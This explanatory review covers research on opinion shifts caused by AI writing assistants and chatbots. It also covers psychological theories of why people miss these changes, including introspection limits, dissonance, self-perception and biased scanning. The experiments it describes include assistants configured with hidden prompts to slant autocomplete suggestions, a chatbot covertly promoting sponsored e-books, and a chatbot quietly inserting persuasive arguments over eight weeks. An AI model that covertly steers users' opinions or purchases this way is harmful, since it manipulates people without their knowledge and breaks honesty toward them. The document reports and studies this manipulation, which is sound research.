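# Opinion shifts people do not notice or attribute to their AI assistant

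## What it means for an opinion shift to go unnoticed

People use AI assistants to draft essays, look up facts and talk through decisions, and an assistant can favour one side of a public question without its user asking. Researchers in psychology, political science and human-computer interaction study whether users' opinions move towards that side and whether users notice. In this field, an attitude shift is a change in how favourably a person judges an issue, usually measured on a rating scale. An opinionated assistant is an AI system that generates text favouring one side of an issue more often than the other, either because someone set it up to do so or because of its training.

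For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues asked people to write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote with an AI autocomplete tool that favoured one answer. When one participant typed "In my view," for example, the tool suggested adding that the death penalty "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment" (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Afterwards, everyone rated their position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". Those who had used the tool gave ratings almost half a point closer to the tool's side than those who had written without it. Yet about three-quarters of the tool's users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had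 influenced their thinking (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

### Slant, movement and cause

A writer in that position may not notice that the suggestions are slanted, and take them for a fair sample of what there is to say. She may not notice that her view has changed, and believe that she always held it. Or she may know that it has changed but put the change down to her own thinking. An unnoticed shift is a change in attitude that the person does not realise has happened. An unattributed shift is one that she does not credit to the source that caused it, whether or not she notices the shift. Perceived influence is how much she says the assistant affected her view, which can be more or less than it really did.

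People can notice that an AI assistant is biased and still have their opinions shift. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Of those who talked to a partisan chatbot, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions appeared to shift about as much as those of participants who did not notice the bias, but only about a hundred people noticed it, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest protective effect of noticing.

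Other people notice an influence but think it is balanced. In an earlier autocomplete experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked users whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Among users whose own view probably matched the assistant's, 34% said it had, and 10% found its suggestions unbalanced. So at least 24% of these users reported an effect but no imbalance.

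People can fail to notice that their opinion has shifted even when they know what they have just read. The psychologists Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams gave students a text that argued for or against spanking as a way to discipline children. Jarrett (2017) reports in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change* that students whose view the text contradicted changed their belief, then remembered their old belief as closer to the new one than it had been. How well they had understood the text made no difference to this error.

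Writing with an assistant makes the cause of an opinion shift especially easy to miss. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) quotes Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on both autocomplete studies, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", but like expressing one's own thoughts with some help. Someone who starts an essay unsure about the death penalty and finishes it opposed may well notice the change and explain that writing forced her to think the matter through, which may even be partly right.

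Some people notice both the shift in their opinion and its cause. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), American voters talked with language models about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Trump supporters who moved towards Biden often said that the model had made convincing points. Other Trump supporters disliked what they took to be a pro-Biden lean, and kept or strengthened their support for Trump.

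Source memory is memory of where an idea or text came from, rather than of its content. For example, a writer may remember the Eighth Amendment argument but forget that the autocomplete supplied it. Confabulation means sincerely giving a reason for one's choice or view that cannot be the real reason. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their choice or answer before presenting it as their own, and they often then defend the switched version.

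### How researchers put a number on a shift

A rating scale is a question with ordered answers that stand for numbers. The death-penalty question had five points, Wolfe and Williams used nine, and some studies let people pick any number from 0 to 100. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) separates a belief switch, a reversal of the user's stance, from a belief shift, the size and direction of any change. A person who goes from 5 to 4 on a five-point scale has shifted without switching, so a study that counts only switches will not record the change.

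Suppose twenty people answer the death-penalty question and are then randomly assigned to write an essay, ten with an opinionated assistant and ten alone. In each group, one person starts at 1, one at 2, six at 3, one at 4 and one at 5, so both groups average 3.0. After the essay, the assistant group averages 3.4, so a before-and-after comparison gives a rise of 0.4 points. But the control group, the ten who wrote alone, also rose from 3.0 to 3.1, perhaps because writing about a question changes some minds whatever tools people use. The assistant's own contribution is the difference between the two changes, 0.3 points. A randomised comparison can provide evidence about cause because random assignment means the groups should not differ systematically in anything except the assistant.

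In groups of ten, three people moving by one point each would account for the whole 0.3, and that could happen by chance. Real experiments therefore enrol hundreds or thousands of people.

Leaving out the control group can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, on topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. A before-and-after comparison of the liberal chatbot's users alone would have wrongly attributed this shift to the chatbot's slant. A subtler problem arises when a chatbot always argues against the user's starting position. People who happen to choose an extreme answer tend to choose a milder one next time, even without a chatbot, and this looks like persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a design of this kind in *A light-touch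 AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They caution that their before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion, though their comparisons between randomly assigned groups are clean estimates of what a warning does.

The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of answers between people. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the average, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. In the example, the starting distances within each group are 2, 1, six zeros, 1 and 2. The squares add up to 10, their average over ten people is 1, and the SD is 1 point. Effect size d is the difference between two groups in SDs, here 0.3 divided by 1, or d = 0.3. (Published studies often pool the spread of both groups, which changes the figure slightly.)

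Standard deviations (SDs) let researchers compare results from different scales, but they are harder to picture than points on a scale. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives both units. A single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, roughly equivalent to one person in two moving one point. Eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments where they fitted moved opinions by 0.034 SD, or about 0.05 points, equivalent to one person in twenty moving one point. In the earlier autocomplete study, 45% of people who wrote with an assistant favourable to social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a difference that Jakesch and colleagues report as d = 0.22.

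These averages don't show how any particular person moved. The 0.4-point rise in the example could come from four people who each moved up one step, from one person who moved from 1 to 5, or from seven who moved up one step and three who moved down one. Among the 312 Trump supporters in *Hidden Persuaders*, 58 moved towards Biden by about 16 percentage points on average and 15 moved further towards Trump by about 10. If the other 239 stayed where they were, the average movement was roughly 2.5 points towards Biden, although almost nobody in the group moved by that amount.

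When someone denies that an assistant influenced her, researchers can check whether the assistant had a slant, because they know how they configured it. They can also check whether her view moved if they have a recorded baseline, meaning her view as she wrote it down before she used the assistant. A recalled baseline, her later report of what she thought before, is only as reliable as her memory. Researchers cannot check whether the assistant caused a single person's shift, because nobody can observe what she would have answered had she written alone. They can ask her, but her reply, called a hypothetical answer, is a guess. So an average shift of half a point in a group whose members mostly deny any influence does not prove each denial wrong. If half the group moved by one point and the rest did not move, the unmoved half could deny it truthfully.

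### Why it matters whether people notice

A person who sees an influence can discount it, argue back or stop using the tool. Three randomised experiments suggest that people in open conversation do resist an influence they have been warned about. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to talk them out of an economic misconception. The strongest version of the message cut persuasion by 28%, and people who read it wrote and argued more. In the other two experiments, Orchinik and Rand warned people more generally that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning cut attitude change by about half.

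With autocomplete, by contrast, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This may be because a chatbot's argument gives the user something to answer, while a suggested half-sentence becomes part of what she is already saying. Neither set of experiments compared the two settings directly, so this explanation is a conjecture. Still, the contrast shows that knowing about a slant gives people a chance to resist it, but they do not always take it.

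In one shopping experiment, people learned of the influence only after they had chosen. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had readers pick an e-book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot, from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When the chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61% of its users picked one, compared with 22% of search engine users, and fewer than one in four of those chatbot users reported any bias. The researchers then revealed the promotion and let everyone reconsider whether to keep the book or take a dollar instead. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, but some changed their minds once they learned of the promotion, which they'd had no reason to do before.

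Unnoticed shifts also make it hard to measure how much influence assistants have. Asking users is the easiest method, but it works worst where the influence is hardest to see. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* gives one example, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites another, in which users did not distinguish a persuasive model from a neutral one. Users' answers can still provide some evidence. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, users of the chatbot that argued covertly rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them than the control group did. A difference that small can't be detected in any one person's answer, and it showed up here only because the experiment had a control group.

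### An unnoticed shift can be a change for the better

A person who doesn't notice that her opinion has shifted is missing something about her own mind, but her new opinion may still be correct. The texts that Wolfe and Williams handed out contained arguments and data, and it is often reasonable to change a belief after reading relevant research. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had instructions to stay truthful and argued for positions on which most academic economists agree. If it persuaded a user who later forgot ever having thought otherwise, she would not notice the shift, but her belief would be more accurate if the economists are right.

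Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. People can forget either kind of influence. A student may weigh a good argument carefully in the morning and by evening forget that they needed it to reach their view. The autocomplete user is harder to classify. The Eighth Amendment argument is a real argument, and she was free to reject it. But if she thought the suggestions were a balanced selection, she had no particular reason to look for opposing arguments.

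## Theories of why people miss changes in their own views

Asking a user whether an assistant changed her view makes sense only if she can tell what changed it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot, because they know the results of their thinking, such as what they now believe, but have little or no direct access to the process that led there. In their account, a person asked why she holds a view considers what would plausibly lead somebody to it and reports the best candidate, rather than recalling how she formed it. This may feel to her like looking inward. Her answer may be right, but only because her theory about people in general happens to fit her own case.

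### Plausible causes and real ones

In their best-known experiment, run as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it might have mattered when the interviewer asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people discounted position because, unlike knit or sheerness, it doesn't sound like a reason to prefer a stocking.

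Another of their experiments is closer to writing with an assistant, because it measured how words people had just read affected the words they produced. Eighty-one students memorised a list of word pairs. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share giving the target answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably had an effect, but their answers had little to do with who had been affected. For some target words, no students reported an influence. For one, more than twice as many reported an influence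 as had probably been influenced.

People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. So a user's claim that an assistant influenced her needs checking as much as a denial does.

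If such reports come from general theories about people, an outsider should be able to produce them too. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how much each detail had affected their ratings, while other people, who had seen no file, guessed how such details would affect them. The two groups' average answers had correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

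Both groups accurately judged what affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence. The readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the readers' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly. People apparently share a good theory of what makes someone seem intelligent, but not of what makes her likeable. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is not evidence of introspection if an outsider could have guessed it.

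Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the cause of a reaction correctly when that cause is easy to notice and sounds plausible, and when few other plausible causes compete with it. For example, someone whom a stranger hits in the street will dislike the stranger and know why. A writing assistant's suggestions are easy to notice, but few people would expect autocomplete to change their mind about the death penalty, and the arguments in the essay offer a more plausible explanation. The theory therefore predicts that most users will deny the tool's influence, whether or not it had any.

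### When a report deserves trust

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, a reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that the pair had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. They also objected that participants could not observe a cause as Nisbett and Wilson defined it. In the job-applicant experiment, for instance, the effect of the spilled coffee is a difference between readers who learned of the accident and readers who didn't, and each reader saw only one version of the file. Smith and Miller reanalysed that experiment with different statistics and found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own judgments. The original analysis had compared group averages, which can hide a reader who reacted unusually and knew it.

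Smith and Miller recommended studying when people have such access, rather than whether they have it. Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a detailed answer in *Verbal Reports as Data*. In their model, people can report what they paid attention to while it is still in short-term memory, which holds their current thoughts. Reports are most reliable when people think aloud during a task or describe a single episode straight afterwards. In one card-sorting experiment they reviewed, people gave reasons for placing each card, and the reasons fitted the placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Reports get worse when the question comes late, asks for a summary of many episodes or concerns something the person never attended to. People then have to infer an answer, and may not realise they are doing so.

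Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were hard to answer from memory. For example, a participant who was asked why he took more electric shock than average had never compared himself with the average. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that people cannot remember how they would have reacted under other conditions, because those reactions never happened. The same is true when users are asked what they would have thought without an assistant.

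On this model, a writer who thinks aloud could reliably say which suggestion she was reading and what she thought of it. But she could not report on arguments that a slanted tool never showed her. If the slant comes from what the tool leaves out, she could not detect it even from a perfect record of her thoughts.

The stockings experiment is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggested that shoppers may have worked from left to right, switching to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would always lead to the right-hand pair. A shopper following it would have been judging quality, and could honestly deny that position mattered. A philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks adds that identical stockings give people no good reason to prefer one pair,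 so any reason they offer must be wrong. The experiment therefore tells us little about people who do have reasons. Nisbett and Wilson themselves conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, and Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, argued more broadly that participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted could account for the results.

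People explain their choices much more accurately when the options really differ. In *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices between options with several attributes, and inferred from each person's choices how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, these weights correlated with the ones people reported at 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as would do so by chance. Participants were also more accurate than informed outsiders, the comparison Nisbett and Wilson had asked for, which is evidence that they were introspecting rather than guessing well.

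There are real reasons for and against the death penalty, so an essay writer is more like these participants than like the stocking shoppers. She may well know which argument persuaded her, but she may not know why she saw that argument and not its rivals. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) draws a related distinction in a critique of the stockings case, arguing that researchers have confused knowing how one made a decision with knowing what caused the decision process to go as it did.

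### Three ways writing can change a view

Nisbett and Wilson tried to explain why people misreport causes. By then, psychologists had spent years studying how writing can change people's views by asking them to write essays against their own opinions. People who felt forced to write, or were paid a lot for it, typically kept their views. Those who felt free to refuse and had little outside reason to write typically moved towards the position in the essay.

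Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, explains these shifts as a way of getting rid of discomfort. For example, a student who favours the death penalty agrees to write an essay against it. Nobody paid or pressed her, so she has no easy excuse for contradicting her own view, and the conflict is unpleasant. Since she can't undo the essay, she can ease the discomfort by softening her view until it fits what she wrote.

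A person experiencing dissonance may notice the discomfort, but dissonance theory predicts that she will not recognise what changed her view. Nisbett and Wilson cite the psychologist Harold Kelley's observation that if people in dissonance experiments saw how much the experimenter's social pressure had shaped their behaviour, they could excuse it by that pressure and would not need to change their attitudes. Philip Zimbardo, who ran several such experiments, told Nisbett and Wilson that he could not remember any participant describing anything like dissonance reduction. In one of his experiments people ate a grasshopper, and a typical explanation was that it had been "no big deal".

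Daryl Bem's self-perception theory (1967) does not rely on discomfort to explain these changes. Bem proposed that people often learn what they think the way they learn what others think, by looking at behaviour and its circumstances. If a woman writes an essay against the death penalty for a large fee, an observer learns little about her opinion. If she writes it for nothing, the observer will assume that she meant it. She draws the same conclusion about herself if her own feelings on the question are weak or unclear. She doesn't compare this conclusion with an older view, so she has no change to notice. When Bem and Keith McConnell asked essay writers to recall their earlier opinions, most of the answers resembled their new opinions, as the theory would predict.

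Irving Janis and his colleagues developed an explanation called biased scanning, which focuses on the arguments a person considers. To write in favour of a position, a person searches her memory for good points on that side and temporarily sets the other side aside. When she next considers the question, the points she has just used come to mind first, and she bases her judgement on them. An opinionated assistant would do part of this search for her, and only on one side.

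The biased scanning account allows for much more awareness. The writer can name the arguments that moved her, may be right about them, and may notice that she has changed her mind. But she is likely to miss that her search for arguments was one-sided, so she credits the shift to having thought the matter through. Biased scanning chiefly predicts shifts that people do not attribute to the assistant, whereas self-perception chiefly predicts unnoticed ones. Dissonance fits either, since a person who has adjusted her view may or may not realise that she once held another.

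### Why dissonance and self-perception are hard to tell apart

In the early 1970s several psychologists looked for an experiment that would decide between Festinger and Bem. Woodyard (1972), in *Self-Perception, Dissonance, and Premanipulation Attitudes*, recruited students who strongly favoured abolishing university fees and others who were close to neutral, then asked half of each group to write an essay in favour of keeping fees. On a nine-point scale, the strong opponents of fees who wrote the essay moved 1.70 points towards its position, compared with 0.40 points for those who wrote nothing. The neutral students who wrote the essay moved 0.30 points the other way, which did not differ significantly from the change among neutral students who wrote nothing.

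Dissonance theory predicts this result, since the essay clashes most with the strongest views. Bem had held that people's earlier attitudes were not relevant to where they ended up. But Woodyard acknowledged that the strong opponents of fees started near the end of the scale and had little room to move except towards the essay. Biased scanning could also explain the result. Someone who has long wanted free tuition may never have looked hard for arguments in favour of fees, so writing the essay would give her more new points to consider than a neutral student would get.

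Other experimenters made people more aware of their earlier views. Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen had students organise their thoughts on an issue before writing an essay against their own side. Michael Ross and Ronald Shulman reminded students after the essay of what they had said a week earlier. Both teams reasoned that this awareness should increase the shift if dissonance causes it, because the clash between view and essay is plainer, but reduce the shift if self-perception causes it, because someone who clearly knows her view doesn't need to infer it. Snyder and Ebbesen's results fitted the self-perception prediction better, while Ross and Shulman's fitted the dissonance prediction.

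Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, argued that these experiments could not have settled the question whatever their results, because each prediction can be reversed. For example, dissonance theorists also hold that commitment makes a belief harder to change. Recalling an earlier view may strengthen a person's commitment to it, in which case the person should shift less.

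Greenwald reversed the self-perception prediction by imagining a demonstrator carrying a sign in favour of abortion. An onlooker who learns that the demonstrator is a priest with a long record of opposing abortion may conclude that his new conviction is especially strong. Similarly, a writer who clearly remembers supporting the death penalty and then sees herself arguing against it may infer that she has been thoroughly converted.

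Salience is only one reason that dissonance theory and self-perception theory are hard to tell apart. When an experiment contradicts dissonance theory, its defenders can reply that the procedure did not create enough dissonance, or that participants relieved it in a way nobody measured. Defenders of self-perception theory can reply that participants were responding to cues the experimenters overlooked. Greenwald concluded that opinion ratings could not decide between the two theories, though he thought physiological measures might provide a real test of dissonance theory. An autocomplete experiment that records only people's opinions before and after writing has the same limit.

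Biased scanning makes a somewhat clearer prediction about the effect of reminding the writer of her earlier view. The shift should be smaller if she recalls her reasons for that view, because they would balance the arguments in the essay. Little should change if a researcher shows her only the rating she once gave, since it adds no arguments.

### Seeing influence in others but not in oneself

Elliot Aronson, another dissonance researcher, told Nisbett and Wilson that when he explained the theory to his participants, they typically found it very plausible and supposed that many people had reasoned that way, "but not they themselves." Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross later named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), which reported that people rate themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American or their own classmates.

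According to Pronin, the blind spot arises because people judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of bias. Bias rarely feels like anything, so they usually find nothing and take this as proof that they were fair. A user of a slanted assistant would likewise search her thoughts, find no sense of having been pushed, and report no influence. She would be quicker to suspect the tool if she saw another user's opinion move towards its side.

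This blind spot differs from what Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts. If people simply judge how plausible a cause sounds, they should give the same answer about themselves as about anyone else. In some studies they do. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which insomniacs fell asleep faster after taking a placebo they believed caused alertness, supposedly because they could blame the pill for their restlessness. When the researchers explained this, the participants did not recognise it in themselves and hardly believed it could happen to anyone. The blind spot should appear where an influence sounds plausible in general but doesn't match the person's own experience. Many people now know that AI systems can be biased, so influence from an assistant may well be of this kind.

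Researchers can look for the blind spot by asking users how much the assistant affected them and how much it would affect other people. If users usually give a higher rating for others, they may be underestimating the effect on themselves, overestimating the effect on others, or both.

### How the three accounts apply to one writer

Suppose Maria mildly supports the death penalty. When asked on a five-point scale whether it should be illegal, she answers 2. She then writes an essay with an AI writing tool that favours abolition, and accepts its suggestions about the Eighth Amendment and the risk of executing an innocent person. When asked the same question afterwards, she answers 3.

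Three theories could explain why a woman who favored the death penalty became less sure of it after choosing to write an essay against it. According to dissonance theory, rereading the essay made her uneasy because she had freely argued against her own view, and doubting that view relieved the unease. According to self-perception theory, she felt no unease. Her opinion was vague to begin with, so when she was asked to rate it, she inferred it from the essay, which was the best clue she had. According to the biased scanning theory, she reconsidered the question and thought first of wrongful executions because she had just been writing about them.

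Maria could deny the tool's influence in all three cases, but she would probably explain her answer differently in each. If dissonance changed her view, she might say that she had always had doubts. If self-perception changed it, she might say that this is simply her opinion. If biased scanning changed it, she might say that the risk to innocent people persuaded her, which would be true but incomplete. The three accounts differ further if the details of the example change.

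| Change to the example | Dissonance | Self-perception | Biased scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria rejects every suggestion and defends the death penalty | No shift towards the tool, because her essay fits her view | No shift towards the tool, and perhaps firmer support for the death penalty, because she sees herself defending it | A shift is possible if the rejected arguments stay on her mind, but not if she thinks of good replies |
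| Maria accepts the suggestions but regards them as the tool's words | A smaller shift, because she has an excuse for what the essay says | A smaller shift, because the essay says little about what she thinks | About the same shift, because the arguments still come to mind |
| Maria starts with no opinion | Little or no shift, because the essay contradicts nothing | A large shift, because she has little else to go on | A shift, because most of the arguments she has considered are on one side |

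The case in which Maria rejects the suggestions is hard to test fairly by looking at people in autocomplete experiments who accept very few, because they probably held firmer views from the start and would be harder to move whichever account is right. A fairer test would randomly assign some participants to read the same suggestions without being able to accept them. If they shifted as much as people who could accept the suggestions, putting the words into one's own essay would not be necessary for the effect, and neither dissonance nor self-perception could easily explain it.

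## Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

Earlier experiments had shown that biased text suggestions could sway what people wrote in restaurant and film reviews. Jakesch and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether a biased writing assistant also changes its users' opinions on a public issue. They recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and showed them a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. Everyone wrote a reply of at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote unaided, 508 people wrote with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 wrote with one that criticised it. The researchers chose a topic on which they thought few people have entrenched views, which probably also made opinions easier to change.

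When a writer paused, the editor sent her text to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. About a second and a half after the pause, a suggested continuation began to appear, letter by letter. She could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or keep typing. To slant the suggestions, the software put a hidden instruction before her text to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. But when a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model continued her argument, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. Raters judged that, with both instructions in place, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of its completions of sentences the writer had begun.

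### Effects on the essay and on the writer

A separate group of 500 people labelled the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad for society and 28% that it is good. People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side, whichever side that was.

On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, wrote 25% jointly with it and accepted 11.5% from it unchanged. About one in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the assistant write more than three-quarters of the post. Haste explains part of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 (critical of social media) to 1 (favourable), the assistants shifted the average post by 0.29 points. The shift was 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds and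 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

The assistants affected people's posts (d = 0.5) more than their opinions. In the survey afterwards, users of the favourable assistant differed from the control group by d = 0.22 and users of the critical assistant by d = 0.19, both in the direction of their assistant's view. So people probably wrote some things that they did not come to believe. Even so, the share of people who called social media good for society was ten percentage points higher among the favourable assistant's users than in the control group. Unless chance explains part of this difference, at least one in ten of those users gave an answer they would not have given if they had written alone.

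Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant's arguments alone changed people's minds. If they had, the researchers would expect a gradual change over the course of each post, but the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because it concerns what people wrote rather than what they thought. A writer may accept a slanted opening sentence without being convinced by it, and the arguments may still persuade her later.

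### What users noticed and what they remembered

Users were more likely to notice the slant when the assistant disagreed with them. About 30% of users whose view it contradicted found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who probably agreed with it. But only about 20% of the users it contradicted reported being influenced, compared with about 34% of those who probably agreed. The users it contradicted also accepted fewer suggestions, so they may have been right to report less influence. Only 15% of them said that the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

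These comparisons depend on knowing what users thought beforehand, but Jakesch and colleagues did not ask people for their overall view before the task, in case stating it made them stick to it. They asked at the end what people had believed before joining the discussion, and used the answers to work out who had already agreed with the assistant's position.

The assistants also shifted what users recalled of their earlier opinions, by 14% of a standard deviation, compared with about 20% for their current opinions. Random assignment should have made the groups' real earlier opinions about the same, so the most likely explanation is that some users who had moved towards the assistant's view remembered their new opinion as the one they had held before. A good part of the shift may therefore have gone unnoticed. Some people may also have adjusted their answer about the past to fit the opinion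 they had just given, without misremembering anything.

Either way, the users who "agreed with the assistant" probably include some whom it had won over minutes earlier. The four awareness figures therefore describe groups that the treatment itself had partly sorted. (Adjusting the survey results for recalled views would cause further trouble, since it would remove some of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.)

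### How suggestions reach the writer's own words

Three years later, several of the same researchers examined how the suggestions had worked. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 of the original writing sessions, sorting suggestions and text into twenty topics such as "Addiction and distraction". They also interviewed 19 new participants about their own sessions.

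The critical assistant's users devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, while the favourable assistant's users devoted more to global connections, friends and family. This carried over into sentences people wrote themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was associated with almost four times the odds of that topic appearing anywhere in the post, and 1.65 times the odds of the writer covering it in their own words. These odds somewhat overstate the assistant's influence, because a writer who has already started on addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups avoid this problem.

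Bhat and colleagues also conclude that users spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions, some of which they might otherwise have spent thinking of their own points. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds, but would have been visible for only 72 seconds if the control group had received them at every comparable pause. The assistant supplied about 31% of the average post but saved only about 7.5% of the writing time, roughly 20 seconds out of 269.

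The interviews took place straight after the writing task, and participants watched a replay of their session while explaining what they had been thinking at particular moments. Ericsson and Simon expected people's reports to be most reliable under conditions close to these. Many participants described reading each suggestion and asking themselves whether they agreed with it. One said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have occurred to them without the assistant. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted the assistant's criticisms one after another because they "weren't wrong".

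Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything the assistant suggested. One participant, when asked whether the assistant had influenced the writing, said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". The participant overlooked that the assistant had helped determine which points came up.

Some participants did notice the slant. One, who disliked social media but was given the assistant that favoured it, called its suggestions "skewed in its agenda" and wrote against them. Another noticed that the post had drifted from a neutral position and did not mind. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common each reaction is, and watching a replay that highlighted every accepted suggestion may have made participants more aware of the assistant than they were while writing.

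### A larger study with recorded baselines

The study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, filled some of the gaps in the social media experiment. It consists of two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), the team preregistered both experiments. Preregistration means filing the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

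In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote unaided. Another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing, then wrote without autocomplete. Dolan reports that autocomplete moved opinions further than the list did. Opinions shifted towards testing even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted no suggested words.

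In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. The baseline therefore did not depend on memory, and the delay made people less likely to feel bound by an answer they had just given. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, which used GPT-4, made suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of people with the assistant shifted from their baselines towards the views it favoured, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

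The second experiment greatly weakens two objections to the social media study. The effect appeared on issues where many people already have firm views, so it is not limited to one mild topic. The researchers also measured each person's change in opinion, so a chance difference in starting opinions cannot easily explain the effect. But the recorded baselines do not show whether people noticed the change. To find that out, the researchers would also have had to ask participants what they remembered thinking weeks earlier and compare the answers with the record.

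### What the comparison with a list rules out

A list of the AI's arguments shifted people's opinions less than autocomplete did. If people actually read the list, the arguments alone do not seem to explain the whole shift with autocomplete.

Autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, but the comparison does not show that putting arguments into one's own essay made the difference. Timing, relevance or attention could explain the whole difference. People read the list before writing but saw the suggestions while writing. Each suggestion continued the writer's current sentence, so it was relevant to her point, and she had to read at least some of it to decide whether to accept it, whereas she could easily skim the list.

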